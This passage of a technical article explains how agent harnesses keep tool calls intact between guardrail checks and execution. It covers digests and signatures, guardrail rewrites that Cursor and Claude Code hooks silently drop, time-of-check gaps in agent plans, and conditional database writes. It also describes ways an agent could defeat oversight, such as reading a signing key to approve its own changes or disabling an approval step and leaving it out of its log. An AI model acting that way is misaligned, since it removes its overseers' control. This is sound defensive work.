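Amounts of money also need a fixed format. Rundgren and colleagues note that floating-point numbers are poorly suited to money because of rounding, and they require programs to write numbers as strings when they don't fit JSON's usual number type. But `"450"` and `"450.00"` are different strings, so the harness has to choose one format. It should also compute the digest from the original string, because a parser can change values while reading them. In one of their examples, `"055"` becomes `"55"`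 and a date gains three zeros for milliseconds.

Long integers can cause a false match, which is more dangerous than a false mismatch. JCS represents numbers as JavaScript does, so a program that parses the record IDs 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 as numbers gives them the same digest. A check of one record would then appear to cover the other. Writing identifiers as strings avoids this.

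JCS preserves the order of lists. This is right for a list of commands, but a list of email recipients usually means the same in any order, so the harness can sort it before making the record. JCS also doesn't add default values, so a call that omits the currency and a call that states the default have different digests. This is another reason to fill in defaults first.

*Faramesh* goes further and gives calls with different field names a shared form. In its example, one call uses a `deploy` tool to put the `payments` service in `prod`, and another has the action `release`, the target `payments` and the environment `production`. *Faramesh* maps both to one deployment with one hash, whereas JCS would produce two hashes. The guarantee then depends on the mapping. If `release` also sent a notice to customers, the shared hash would hide that difference from the guardrail.

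### Plain and keyed digests

Anyone can compute a plain digest such as SHA-256, so it reveals a change only if whoever made the change couldn't also replace the digest. A keyed digest requires a secret, so someone without it can't produce a valid digest for altered data. The usual method is HMAC, which hashes the data together with a shared key. A digital signature serves a similar purpose with two keys, a private one for signing and a public one for verifying.

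Which of these a harness needs depends on where the record goes between the check and dispatch:

- **Within one process**, a plain digest is enough to catch accidental changes, and comparing the canonical bytes directly works just as well. Neither protects against hostile code in the same process, because that code could replace the function that makes the comparison.
- **Between several processes**, a plain digest is enough if the checker sends it to the tool's process over a connection that nobody else can write to. The record itself can then take any route. If the record and its digest travel together through a shared queue, the harness needs a keyed digest.
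- **In storage that others can write to**, the harness needs a keyed digest or a signature. Otherwise, someone who changes the amount from 450 to 4,500 can recompute the SHA-256 hash and store both.

The key has to stay out of reach of the agent and its tools. If an agent can run shell commands on the machine that stores the key, it may be able to read the key and approve its own changes.

With HMAC, any program that can verify a digest can also create one. This is acceptable when the guardrail and the executor belong to the same team, but it is not enough to prove to an outsider who authorized a payment. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that the HMAC receipts in an earlier system by the first author have this limit. A signature is better for proving this, and it also lets the payment service verify records without being able to create them.

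*ZeroGate* (2026), a system for controlling agents' actions, combines a plain hash with a signature. It writes an approved action with sorted fields, computes a SHA-256 hash of everything except the hash field, and signs the hash together with a fixed label. The label prevents a signature made for another purpose from counting as an approval. The verifier recomputes the hash, because otherwise someone could alter the action undetected by leaving the signed hash in place. It then selects a key from its own list of trusted keys and checks the signature.

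The *ZeroGate* paper also says that its serialization rules are not a proven cross-language standard. They are adequate as long as the same code writes and verifies the records, but a team adding a service in another language should use JCS or test the two implementations against each other.

A valid signature doesn't show that a record is new. Someone with access to the queue could put last week's signed payment back in it, so the executor has to store the operation identifiers it has already used. Keyed approval tokens build on the same idea.

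### How a record can fail to protect the call

Freezing an object, like copying it, often protects only the top level. Python can wrap a dictionary in a read-only view, but the values inside remain editable:

```python
from types import MappingProxyType

args = {"payee": {"name": "Norvik AS", "account": "1111"}, "amount": 450}
record = MappingProxyType(dict(args))

record["payee"]["account"] = "9999"    # succeeds
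record["amount"] = 4500                # raises TypeError
```

The amount is safe and the account number isn't. JavaScript's `Object.freeze` and Python's frozen data classes have the same limit. A function that freezes the whole structure has to rebuild every level:

```python
def freeze(value):
    if isinstance(value, dict):
        return MappingProxyType({k: freeze(v) for k, v in value.items()})
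    if isinstance(value, list):
        return tuple(freeze(v) for v in value)
    if value is None or isinstance(value, (str, int, float, bool)):
        return value
    raise TypeError("unexpected type in a tool call")
```

The last line matters because an unknown type might have mutable contents. The function also makes the deep copy, since it builds new containers as it goes.

A simpler option is for the harness to keep the canonical bytes from step 5 as the record, since bytes in Python and strings in JavaScript are already immutable. The harness can then parse a fresh copy for the guardrail and another for the tool, so the guardrail's edits to its copy don't change the tool's. Parsing twice is safe here because both copies come from the same parser and from text without duplicate fields.

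A more basic mistake is to make a perfect record and not use it:

```python
record = freeze(args)
log.write(record)
if guardrail(record) == "allow":
    tool(args)                         # runs the live object
```

If another hook changes `args` while the guardrail is working, the tool receives the changed version and the log shows the approved one. The log then misleads an investigator, because it records a payment that never took place. To detect the change with a digest, the harness has to compute the second digest from the object it hands to the tool. If it computes both digests from `record`, they will always match.

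The record can also fix a name without fixing what the name refers to. In the Unix attack, the path `/tmp/X` stayed the same while what it referred to changed. Where possible, the record should therefore contain the thing itself, such as a supplier's account number rather than the supplier's name. For an upload, the harness can read the file once, record a digest of the contents and send the bytes it has already read, so a later change to the file has no effect. For file writes, *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* includes the path, the bytes and the file mode in what it authorizes. A record can't fix some facts, such as whether a flight has departed, so the harness has to check those again at dispatch, for example by comparing a revision number.

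For shell commands, the record protects the text only until the harness hands over the command, and several programs may still parse it after that. Adding more quotation marks is a poor defence, because the next program parses those too. When Yang and colleagues injected 30 faults at known points, requoting every argument repaired only three. Their repair tool, INTACT, delivers a command through a channel that the faulty component doesn't parse, such as a file that the shell reads or a list of separate arguments. If no such channel can carry the command, INTACT refuses to run it. A harness that dispatches commands from a record should do the same.

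### Comparing the record with the tool's receipt

*HarnessMinusMinus* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, October 2026), a report about reducing cost, describes a harness that compares stored arguments with tool receipts. After writing a program, a coding agent can often specify its next two commands in advance, one to compile the program and one to test it. Most harnesses would still call the model again before each command. HarnessMinusMinus has the model write such commands ahead of time, with complete arguments and a condition for each, and runs each command without another model call once its condition holds.

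If several stored actions are ready, a selector chooses one by returning its identifier. It has no means of writing arguments. The harness reads the arguments from storage, runs the action through the ordinary tool interface and compares the stored values with the tool's receipt. If they match and the harness made no model call in between, it issues a certificate with six items:

- a hash of the stored plan
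- the identifier of the action
- the receipt of the preceding action
- the exact arguments
- the tool's receipt
- the identifier of the skipped model call

On 98 programming tasks, this produced 18 valid certificates with OpenAI's Codex and 147 with DeepSeek Harness, another coding agent. The comparison can also be incomplete. In an earlier development run, an audit verified 227 substitutions but left 22 actions from one failed episode unresolved.

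Jiang and colleagues explicitly assume that nothing modifies the plan after the model writes it and that the receipts are faithful. Under those assumptions, a matching certificate is evidence that the tool received the stored arguments. If a hook changed a stored amount from 450 to 4,500 before dispatch, the tool would receive and report 4,500, so the stored and reported values would match. A checker could detect the edit from the plan's hash only by recomputing it and comparing it with the original hash. The algorithm above therefore computes its digest before the check and compares it again at dispatch.

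Even a faithful receipt may not show a currency that the tool adds internally. The comparison also comes after execution, so it can reveal a wrong payment but can't prevent one.

A match also doesn't show that the action was right. Jiang and colleagues note that software can verify that the arguments are complete, but can't verify by parsing that the decision is correct. They add that a certificate can be valid even if the tool's behaviour has changed since the model wrote the plan. In their version for agents that operate a screen, the button may move after the click's coordinates are stored, so the harness compares the stored image of that part of the screen with the current one before it clicks.

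Checking what a call changed catches some of what receipts miss. *EPISTEME* (2026), a system for coding agents, has the model declare what each call is for, then records the arguments, the output and the files that changed. If a call declared read-only changes a file, the system counts it as a contradiction. For a payment, the equivalent is to fetch the completed transaction from the bank and compare its account, amount and currency with the record.

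The harness has to keep this evidence where the agent can't edit it. *EPISTEME* writes its journal outside the agent's workspace after each call, so the entries also survive if the agent crashes. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) explains that this separation is needed because an agent that can switch off an approval step could also leave that change out of a record it controls.

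## Making the guardrail's rewritten arguments the ones that run

A call record protects a call from changes after the check, but some guardrails deliberately rewrite a risky call's arguments and allow the repaired version. The tool then has to receive the rewritten arguments. If the harness runs the model's original arguments instead, the tool does what the repair should have prevented, and the log shows an allowed call.

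A test can catch a harness that drops the guardrail's changes by comparing the guardrail's output with the tool's input. Comparing the model's proposal with the tool's input won't catch this fault, because the two are identical when the changes are lost.

### When to repair a call

A guardrail that can rewrite a tool call has more power than one that can only block it. It might remove an API key from an email, move a file write into a safe directory or lower a payment to the company's limit. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a theoretical paper on agent guardrails, traces the idea to the "edit automata" of Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), monitors that can suppress a program's actions and reinsert them. It adds that the theory fits agents imperfectly, partly because the effects of their actions may be irreversible. Losing a guardrail's edit can therefore do lasting harm, since nobody can recall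 an API key from an email that has already gone out.

A repair can also change too much. Older designs called shields could replace an unsafe action with a different, safe one. *LEANGUARD* instead looks for a modified version of the agent's proposed call that still does what the user wanted, then proves that this version complies with the policy.

Capping a payment is a questionable fix even when the harness applies the cap correctly. Suppose the agent proposes to pay Norvik AS 517.50 euros and the guardrail lowers this to 500. That leaves 17.50 euros unpaid, so the model may propose a second payment. Because that payment is also under the limit, the company would pay the full amount in two parts. A denial would have left the decision to someone with the authority to make an exception. Redaction is usually a better use of rewriting, because most messages still make sense without the secret.

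The guardrail can also have the model repair the call. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives the guardrail's feedback and either refuses the task in plain text or proposes a new call, which the guardrail checks again. *GuardianAgentBench* similarly uses short messages, such as one naming a missing `user_id`. This requires another model call, and the new proposal may be no better. But the harness doesn't need code to adopt rewritten arguments, because it only runs calls that the model proposed and the guardrail allowed.

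### Editing in place and returning a new value

A harness can accept rewritten arguments in two ways. In one, the guardrail edits the dictionary it receives:

```python
def cap_amount(args):
    if args["amount"] > 500:
        args["amount"] = 500
    return "allow"
```

This works only if the harness later passes the same dictionary to the tool. To guard against edits by other code, a careful developer might give the guardrail a copy instead. That breaks the repair:

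```python
if cap_amount(deepcopy(args)) == "allow":
    pay(**args)                        # the cap changed only the copy
```

The guardrail lowers the amount in the copy, the harness pays the original 4,500, and no error appears. A frozen record would be safer here because the edit would raise an exception, which the harness can treat as a denial.

The guardrail's author can make the same mistake by writing `args = {**args, "amount": 500}`, which builds a new dictionary instead of editing the harness's. Editing in place can also leave a call half repaired if the guardrail crashes between two changes.

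In the other interface, the guardrail returns a new value and the harness has to adopt it:

```python
def cap_amount(args):
    if args["amount"] > 500:
        return {"decision": "allow", "args": {**args, "amount": 500}}
    return {"decision": "allow"}

result = cap_amount(args)
if result["decision"] == "allow":
    pay(**args)                        # ignores result["args"]
```

The guardrail rewrites the arguments correctly, but the harness reads only "allow" and runs the call with the original arguments. A developer can easily make this mistake when adding rewriting to a harness that previously supported only allow and deny, because every place that dispatches a call has to start using the rewritten arguments. Any test with a payment under 500 still passes despite the bug.

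A separate verdict for rewrites makes the omission harmless:

```python
if result["decision"] == "allow":
    run(args)
elif result["decision"] == "rewrite":
    run(recheck(result["args"]))
else:
    refuse()
```

A harness without the middle branch refuses the payment. Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, don't have this protection. In both, a hook can return "allow" with the new arguments in an extra field, so code that doesn't read the field runs the original call.

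### Lost rewrites in Cursor

Cursor's `preToolUse` hooks return rewritten arguments in a field called `updated_input`. Users on Cursor's forum have reported that Cursor ignores this field for some tools.

Cursor's Task tool starts a second agent, called a subagent, and gives it a prompt. In the thread *preToolUse hook updated_input is silently ignored for the Task tool*, a user's hook added an invented secret code to that prompt, and the user then asked the subagent to report the code. The subagent didn't know it, and the log entry for its task contained only the original prompt. Cursor's staff replied that the updated prompt doesn't reach the subagent, although rewriting works for other tools. This suggests that the rewrite didn't fail because the hook had returned an incomplete object, with only the `prompt` field.

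*preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)* describes the same fault with file contents. The hook returned the complete input with the text replaced by a marker. Cursor logged the response but wrote the original text to disk. A staff member reproduced this and explained that Cursor applies only a rewritten `file_path` for the Write tool, while for shell commands it applies a rewritten command, working directory and timeout. A team that tested its redaction hook on shell commands would see it work and could still write secrets to files.

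The hook in that report also asked for the user's approval, but Cursor showed no prompt. According to the staff reply, Cursor accepts the value "ask" from this hook but doesn't enforce it yet. The reply describes two workarounds. A later hook can rewrite the file after the edit, but the original text is briefly on disk. If the original text must never reach the disk, the hook can instead deny the write and tell the agent to propose a corrected one.

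In a third case, the hook receives an incomplete call. An agent can read part of a file by specifying where to start and how many lines to read. Cursor's staff confirmed in *preToolUse hook drops line range parameters (offset/limit) on ReadFile tool calls (v3.2.18)* that the tool gets these values but the hook gets only the path. The hook therefore can't limit how much the agent reads. It also can't return a complete call. If it returned its input with a new path, the line range would be missing, and a harness that used that result unchanged could read the whole file.

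Cursor doesn't consider every such report a bug. *Bug: beforeSubmitPrompt hook updated_input is silently stripped* concerns a hook that runs on the user's prompt, and Cursor staff replied that this hook doesn't currently support rewriting. The user's hook appeared to work because Cursor's validator accepts unknown fields and ignores them.

### The rtk report about Claude Code

rtk is a command-line program that makes the output of shell commands more compact. Its hook for Claude Code rewrites `ls -la` to `rtk ls -la`, for example. For some commands, the hook returns the rewritten command without a decision, so that Claude Code will ask the user about it.

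*Exit 3 updatedInput mutations silently dropped in permissive Claude Code Bash modes* (2026), issue 1233 in rtk's GitHub repository, reports that Claude Code runs the original command when its settings allow shell commands without a prompt. In the session log it cites, the command is the original one and the output has the long format of plain `ls -la`.

The logged command is weak evidence that the original command ran, because a log of what the model wrote would look the same whether or not the rewrite took effect. The output format is better evidence, but it doesn't show where the rewrite was lost. The user confirmed that rtk produces the rewrite for this command, but the issue contains no record of what the hook returned to Claude Code in that session.

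Anthropic's developer guide now contradicts the report. It says rewritten arguments still apply when a hook returns no decision, and that the call then goes through normal permission evaluation. Either Claude Code has changed since April 2026 or the rewrite never reached it. Anyone who depends on this case should test it on the installed version.

| Reported fault | Version and date | Who has confirmed it |
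|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Task tool: the subagent gets the original prompt | 2.4.37, logs from 16 February 2026 | Cursor staff, who passed it on |
| Claude Code with rtk: the original command runs when there is no prompt | "Current" version, 11 April 2026 | One user, in an issue filed with rtk |
| Cursor, user prompt: the rewrite has no effect | 3.2.7, built on 22 April 2026 | Cursor staff, who call it expected behaviour |
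| Cursor, ReadFile: the hook gets only the path | 3.2.18, undated | Cursor staff, who gave no date for a fix |
| Cursor, Write tool: Cursor writes the original text | 3.12.10, reported with a command-line version dated 9 July 2026 | Cursor staff, who reproduced it |

None of the staff replies announces a fix, but Cursor may have released one since.

### What Claude Code does with `updatedInput`

In Claude Code, `updatedInput` replaces the whole input, so Anthropic's hooks reference tells developers to include the unchanged fields along with the changed ones. Some of its samples are easy to misread, because one returns only a placeholder called `field_to_modify` and another only a shell command. The sample for the tool that asks the user questions is a better model because it returns the original questions with the answers added.

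Two third-party sources say that Claude Code merges the returned fields into the original input: a developer's notes, *Hook Stdout Schema Reference*, and the help text of a PowerShell script, *Write-ClaudeHookUpdatedInput.ps1*. A developer who relied on this description to redirect a file write might return only the new path and lose the file's content.

Another developer's experience supports Anthropic's version. *PreToolUse Hooks Do Not Work with Task Tool* describes a hook that returned only a new prompt for a subagent, after which Claude Code failed because the field specifying the subagent's type was missing. This is one user's account, and it is inconsistent, because it also concludes that Claude Code never calls hooks for this tool. The official reference should still settle the question for current versions, and the notes that describe merging may be about an older one.

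Returning every field works under both rules unless the repair deletes a field. For example, if a guardrail repairs the forged invoice payment from earlier by removing the `account` field, a harness that replaces the input drops the forger's account number, but one that merges restores it from the original input. A developer who moves a hook between harnesses should therefore test a deletion as well as a change.

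Claude Code checks its permission rules against the rewritten input, so a hook can't bypass a deny rule by writing a denied command into a call and returning "allow". Claude Code also rechecks input rewritten by `PermissionRequest` hooks against the deny and ask rules. But other `PreToolUse` hooks running in parallel don't receive the rewritten input, so a limit that must hold for the final arguments belongs in a permission rule or in the tool.

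The hook's decision also determines whether the user sees the change. "Ask" shows the rewritten input in the permission prompt, while "allow" normally skips the prompt. "Ask" is the better choice when a rewrite changes the meaning of a call, for example by changing the amount or recipient.

Anthropic says that when several `PreToolUse` hooks rewrite the same call, Claude Code doesn't merge the rewrites or guarantee which one the tool runs with. It advises developers to let only one hook rewrite a given tool's input. If the hooks return different decisions, Claude Code applies the strictest one. Suppose one hook removes an API key from a shell command and another raises the command's timeout, and both return "allow" with a complete input. If Claude Code uses the second hook's input, the command runs with the key still in it. A single hook that makes both changes in sequence avoids this.

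A rewrite can also disappear while the call goes ahead. Anthropic's documentation implies at least four ways:

- The hook crashes, times out or prints invalid JSON. By default, Claude Code then continues with the call. Since version 2.1.295, developers can set `onFailure` to `"block"` on hooks that run a command or contact a web server, as Anthropic explains.
- The user's shell profile prints a line before the hook's JSON. Claude Code then treats all of the output as plain text and shows no error. Plain text doesn't count as a failure, so `onFailure` doesn't help.
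- The hook puts `updatedInput` at the top level of its response instead of inside `hookSpecificOutput`.
- The hook is registered for Bash, and Claude starts a shell command through another tool, Monitor. Since version 2.1.314, the hook runs on such commands and can deny them, but its rewrites have no effect.

Claude Code's debug log records hook output that doesn't start as JSON and any fields Claude Code didn't recognise. A developer can search the log for both after installing a hook.

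### Rules for accepting a rewrite

A harness that accepts rewrites can avoid most of these faults by following five rules:

1. The guardrail returns a complete new call, even if it changed nothing.
2. The harness checks the new call against the tool's schema and sends it through every guardrail again.
3. The harness limits how many times this can happen.
4. The harness rejects a response with missing or unknown fields.
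5. The harness refuses the call if it can't apply the rewrite.

In code, with `Refused` as an exception that stops the call:

```python
def settle(args, guardrails, max_rounds=3):
    for _ in range(max_rounds):
        changed = False
        for guardrail in guardrails:
            result = guardrail(deepcopy(args))
            if set(result) != {"decision", "args"}:
                raise Refused("missing or unknown field")
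            if result["decision"] != "allow":
                raise Refused("denied")
            new_args = validate(result["args"])      # the tool's schema
            if canonical(new_args) != canonical(args):
                changed = True
            args = new_args
        if not changed:
            return args
    raise Refused("the guardrails did not agree")
```

The function returns only when every guardrail has checked the same arguments without changing them. The harness then creates the call record from the result, and any guardrail or person who evaluates the record can only allow or deny it.

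Each guardrail gets its own copy of `args`, so it can affect the call only through the value it returns. `validate` rejects a call with a missing field, which catches a guardrail written for a harness that merges returned fields into the original arguments. An exception inside a guardrail also stops the call, unless the surrounding code catches it and continues.

Without the limit on rounds, two guardrails could rewrite a call forever. Suppose one converts every payment to pounds because the paying account is in pounds, and the other converts it to euros because the policy is in euros. Apart from rounding, the call is the same at the end of each round as at the start. A harness that compared only those two versions would accept the call, although the first guardrail would change it again. The `changed` flag catches this, and the function refuses the payment after three rounds. The developer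 then has to fix the conflict between the guardrails.

Repeating the checks takes little compute for simple rules but a lot for guardrails that call a model. These guardrails may also word a redaction differently each time, so the arguments may never stop changing. Such a guardrail could rewrite the call in the first round and only allow or deny it after that.

Refusing calls that the harness can't process probably has only a modest downside. Of the 1,702 calls that *LEANGUARD* didn't dispatch in its evaluation, 1,613 were policy denials, 17 had arguments that didn't fit the tool's schema, and 72 were what the paper calls adapter faults.

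### The payment in both orders

The order of the guardrails still matters. Suppose one guardrail converts payments to euros, and another caps any amount at 500, whatever the currency. The agent proposes two payments, one of 450 pounds and one of 5,200 Norwegian kroner. The assumed rates are 1.15 euros to the pound, as before, and 0.085 euros to the krone.

| Proposal | Convert, then cap | Cap, then convert |
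|---|---|---|
| 450 GBP | 517.50 EUR, then 500 EUR | 450 GBP, then 517.50 EUR |
| 5,200 NOK | 442 EUR, then 442 EUR | 500 NOK, then 42.50 EUR |

Converting first keeps both payments within the limit and pays the kroner invoice in full. If the cap is applied first, it compares an amount in pounds or kroner with a limit in euros. The payment in pounds then exceeds the limit by 17.50 euros. The payment in kroner was already within the limit, but the cap cuts it anyway, and the supplier receives less than a tenth of what the company owes.

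The `settle` function repairs only one of these mistakes, because repeated checks can enforce a limit but can't recover information that an earlier rewrite removed. When the cap runs first, the payment in pounds is 517.50 euros after the first round. The cap lowers it to 500 in the second round, and nothing changes in the third. The payment in kroner is already 42.50 euros after the first round, and no guardrail changes that amount in the second.

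Guardrails that convert values to a standard form should therefore run before those that enforce limits. The cap also needs a rule for currencies, such as refusing any amount that isn't in euros. Running the guardrails in the wrong order would then stop both payments, and someone would notice the mistake.

A hook may also redirect file paths into a sandbox. If it puts `/sandbox` in front of `/../etc/hosts`, the result is `/sandbox/../etc/hosts`, which starts with the safe directory but resolves to `/etc/hosts`. The harness has to resolve the rewritten path before it checks whether the file is inside the sandbox.

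### Keeping both versions of the call

After a rewrite, there are two calls to keep track of, the one the model proposed and the one the tool executed. Overwriting the first with the second in the conversation history may be simpler and would show the model what actually happened, but the history would then contain a message the model never wrote.

Some model providers check for such edits. Claude produces reasoning before its answer, and its API returns this reasoning to developers in encrypted "thinking blocks". A support article from Anthropic says that the API now checks that a thinking block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, and returns an error if they don't match. Anthropic says such edits are also a common technique for illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's output. If a harness edits an earlier tool call, the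 thinking blocks after it no longer match their history. Developers can have the API remove these blocks, but the model then continues without its earlier reasoning.

The harness should therefore leave the proposed call in the history and report the change in the tool's result, for example as "paid 500 EUR; the company limit reduced the amount from 517.50". Without this note, the model would treat the invoice as fully paid. In Claude Code, the hook that rewrites a call can add the note through the `additionalContext` field, which Claude receives with the result. After the guardrail redacts a secret, the harness should report the removal without repeating the secret.

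An investigator also needs both the proposed call and the executed one. For example, the proposed call shows that the model tried to send an API key, and the executed call shows whether the key was sent. The user who reported the rtk fault had only the proposed command and had to infer the executed one from the format of its output. Claude Code hooks can log both, because a hook that runs before the tool call gets the model's input and a hook that runs after it gets the arguments sent to the tool. Both hooks get the same identifier for the call, so a program can match the two log entries. If a guardrail redacts secrets, the log of proposed calls will still contain them, so it needs stricter access controls than the log of executed calls.

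## Keeping outside facts valid until the call runs

A harness can deliver exactly the call that the guardrail checked and still do the wrong thing, because the facts the guardrail relied on may have changed. In the payment example, someone may edit the supplier's account number after the guardrail approves the payment to Norvik AS.

If the call record contains the old account number, 1111, a thief's edit can't redirect the money. But the edit may be a correction, made because Norvik AS changed banks or because the company found out that 1111 was the thief's account. The tool would then send the money to an account the company no longer wants to pay. The harness therefore has to detect the edit before it pays, or block edits until the payment is complete.

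### The gap between two tool calls

Lilienthal and Hong built a benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, to measure how often an agent's plans contain such a gap. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment where agents handle bank accounts, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. They removed tasks about prompt injection (instructions hidden in the data an agent reads) and tasks with only one tool call, which left 66. They then checked each reference solution by hand and labelled a task vulnerable if one call read something and a later call relied on it staying the same. Fifty-six tasks met this definition.

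A task counts as vulnerable because of the order of its calls, even if no attack has succeeded and nobody would have a reason to change the data. The figure of 56 therefore measures how common the opportunity for an attack is, at least in these tasks.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences, with GPT-4o as the main model. In the first, a model rewrites the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later. For example, a request to see whether a file exists and then open it becomes one to open it only if it exists at that moment. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53, and no safe plan became vulnerable. Lilienthal and Hong suggest the requests were too explicit to leave the agent much choice of tools. Rewording also can't make an operation conditional if the tool has no such option.

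The second defence is a monitor that watches for pairs of tools that could form a check and a use. GPT-4o marked these pairs in advance from the tool descriptions. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent's own planner produced. Its reported accuracy scores imply almost no false alarms, but there were only about ten safe tasks to test this on. The monitor missed so much because it used only the tool descriptions, while the people who labelled the sequences also considered the user's request and the plan.

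The third defence replaces a vulnerable pair of tool calls with a fused tool that reads and then acts. In the Slack environment, this cut the average delay between the two operations from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three defences together, the share of executed trajectories containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the other results, because it corresponds to about 8 of the 66 tasks, while 55 of them (83%) had vulnerable plans. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference. The 12% may count only the trajectories that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is also about 8. If so, most vulnerable trajectories would be missing from both percentages. Until someone clarifies this, 12% shouldn't serve as an estimate of how often agents have this fault.

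The published logs also show a limit of the fused tools. In one task, the agent reads a web page, writes a post based on it and proposes to publish the post. The monitor then swaps in a fused tool that reads the page again and publishes the post, but the text still comes from the first reading. The log shows no comparison of the two readings, and without one, the second reading doesn't prevent an outdated post from being published.

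### Why a shorter delay leaves the gap open

Suppose changes to a record arrive at random, one a minute on average. The chance of at least one change within *t* seconds is 1 − e^(−t/60), which is about 2.8% for a delay of 1.70 seconds and 0.12% for 0.07 seconds. Even with the shorter delay, the chance that a change falls in at least one gap over 1,000 calls is about 69%.

These odds apply only to changes unrelated to what the agent does, but someone can also time a change to fall within the gap. For instance, a website's operator knows when an agent has requested a page and can change the page right after responding. A gap of 0.07 seconds may be long enough for that.

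Zheng and colleagues measured both situations using sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, implemented on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. In both, a program read a row, checked it and then wrote to it unconditionally. When other programs changed rows at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts ended in an unsafe write. When they forced the change to happen between the check and the write, 45.5% of attempts did, the same share as with no check.

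### Web pages that change before the click

In browser agents, the gap can occur within a single step. The agent looks at a page, spends several seconds choosing an action and then clicks, by which time the page may have changed. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source agents on nine pages of their own and five real websites. Some of the pages moved or covered an element, others updated a price or another value, and others let a code or session expire.

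All ten agents failed every test with changed values or expired sessions. Seven also failed every test with a changed layout. The other three identify a button by its place in the page's structure instead of its position on the screen, so their clicks either reach the intended button or fail. Identifying the button this way doesn't help when the button stays the same but the price next to it changes.

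The results on real websites are weaker evidence of danger. In two of the five tests, the agent had to report a price that updates every few seconds, and an outdated answer counted as a failure. These tests show that the gap exists on ordinary websites, but an outdated answer is far less serious than an unwanted purchase.

Jiang and colleagues also built a defence. While the agent is thinking, the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes. Just before acting, the harness checks this record and, if it contains any change, cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested the defence on one agent, running each of the 14 cases ten times, and it prevented every failure. Warning the agent in its prompt to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

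A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between looking at the record and acting. In two further sets of 1,000 timed trials, changes got through twice in one set and three times in the other. These low numbers depend on the attacker not knowing when the agent will act, so an agent with more predictable timing would be easier to attack. If the agent takes between 10 and 15 seconds to decide, and every moment in that range is equally likely, the attacker's best guess lands in the gap 0.13 / 5 = 2.6% of the time.

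The defence can also prevent a failure but leave the task unfinished. Many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, such as a new advertisement, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that these changes can stop the agent too. If a page's price updates every few seconds and the agent needs ten seconds to act, the defence might cancel almost every action.

### Conditional writes

The gap closes when the system that stores the data checks it and acts on it in one atomic step. The simplest form is a conditional write. Each edit to a record increases its version number, and the harness notes the number when it reads the record for the check. It then makes the write depend on that number:

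```sql
UPDATE invoices
SET status = 'approved', version = version + 1
WHERE id = 881 AND version = 17;
```

If someone has edited the invoice since the check, its version is 18 or higher, so the database changes no rows. The harness has to check for this and treat it as a refusal. Many other services have an equivalent. Zheng and colleagues mention the HTTP header `If-Match`, the `resourceVersion` field in Kubernetes (a system for running software on clusters of machines) and condition expressions in Amazon's DynamoDB database.

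The harness has to supply the version number instead of taking it from the model. Zheng and colleagues had three small models propose actions together with the version they expected. When the database checked the current version against the model's number, 4.9% of decisions ended in an unsafe write. Phi-4-mini miscopied the version number in 43.7% of its proposals. If it wrote 18 instead of 17 and a harmful edit then raised the version to 18, the numbers matched and the write went through. When the database checked against version numbers recorded by the harness, the same proposals led to no unsafe writes. The models that copied numbers more reliably caused far fewer errors, but there is no reason to depend on reliable copying.

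A version check also stops calls that are still safe. If a colleague adds a comment to the invoice, the version rises and the approval fails. The alternative is to state the facts that matter:

```sql
UPDATE invoices
SET status = 'approved'
WHERE id = 881 AND status = 'open'
  AND supplier_id = 31 AND amount = 450;
```

A comment no longer gets in the way, and a changed amount still does. Zheng and colleagues compared several approaches in scripted tests where a change always arrived at the worst moment:

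| Approach | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the call | Safely completed | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write without a check | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.22 ms |
| Check first, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Condition: nothing in the system has changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% | 0.13 ms |
| Condition: the record's version is the same | 0% | 80% | 38.1% | 0.10 ms |
| Condition: the relevant facts still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.19 ms |
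| Serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% | 0.68 ms |
| Row lock | 0% | 0% | 89.8% | 0.52 ms |

Apart from a few tests with no change, half were designed to include a harmful change and half a harmless one, so the percentages don't predict how often a real system would block a call. The ranking of the approaches is more informative. When harmless changes are common, a version check can stop much of an agent's legitimate work.

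Listing the relevant facts has a drawback too, because someone has to think of all of them. Zheng and colleagues tried five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, including an expired approval and a worker quota that had run out. The condition on facts let all five through, while the version check stopped the three that changed the record itself. A version check is therefore the better default for a payment, which is costly to get wrong and rarely has to happen within seconds. Conditions on facts suit records that many programs update constantly.

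The refusal message also affects how often models retry. In a further test where no retry was safe, models tried the same action again after 48.2% of refusals when the message mentioned only a changed version and included a possibly outdated copy of the data. The rate fell to 26.6% when the message included current data instead, and to 1.6% when it stated the failed condition and the value the database had found. A specific message reduces pointless retries, but the database must still enforce the condition.

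### Transactions and locks

The payment depends on the supplier's record, and the payment itself is a new row in a different table. A condition on one row isn't enough for this. A transaction groups several database operations, and a lock inside it keeps other programs from changing a row until the transaction ends:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE id = 31 FOR UPDATE;
-- ROLLBACK here unless the account is still '1111'
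INSERT INTO payments (supplier_id, account, amount, currency)
VALUES (31, '1111', 450, 'EUR');
COMMIT;
```

`FOR UPDATE` locks the supplier's row. Anyone who tries to edit the account number has to wait until the payment is in the table. The program that sends payments to the bank should use the account number in the payment's row and not look it up again.

Without a lock, a supplier check written as a subquery in the `INSERT` statement can miss a change made by an overlapping transaction. In a test by Zheng and colleagues, an agent deletes a file that nothing refers to while another program adds a reference to it. A subquery stopped the deletion if the reference was already in the database. But when the two operations overlapped, the deletion went ahead in all 100 trials, because the subquery can read a snapshot from before the other program's transaction finished. Making both programs lock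 the file's row first prevented every unsafe deletion and raised the median time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds.

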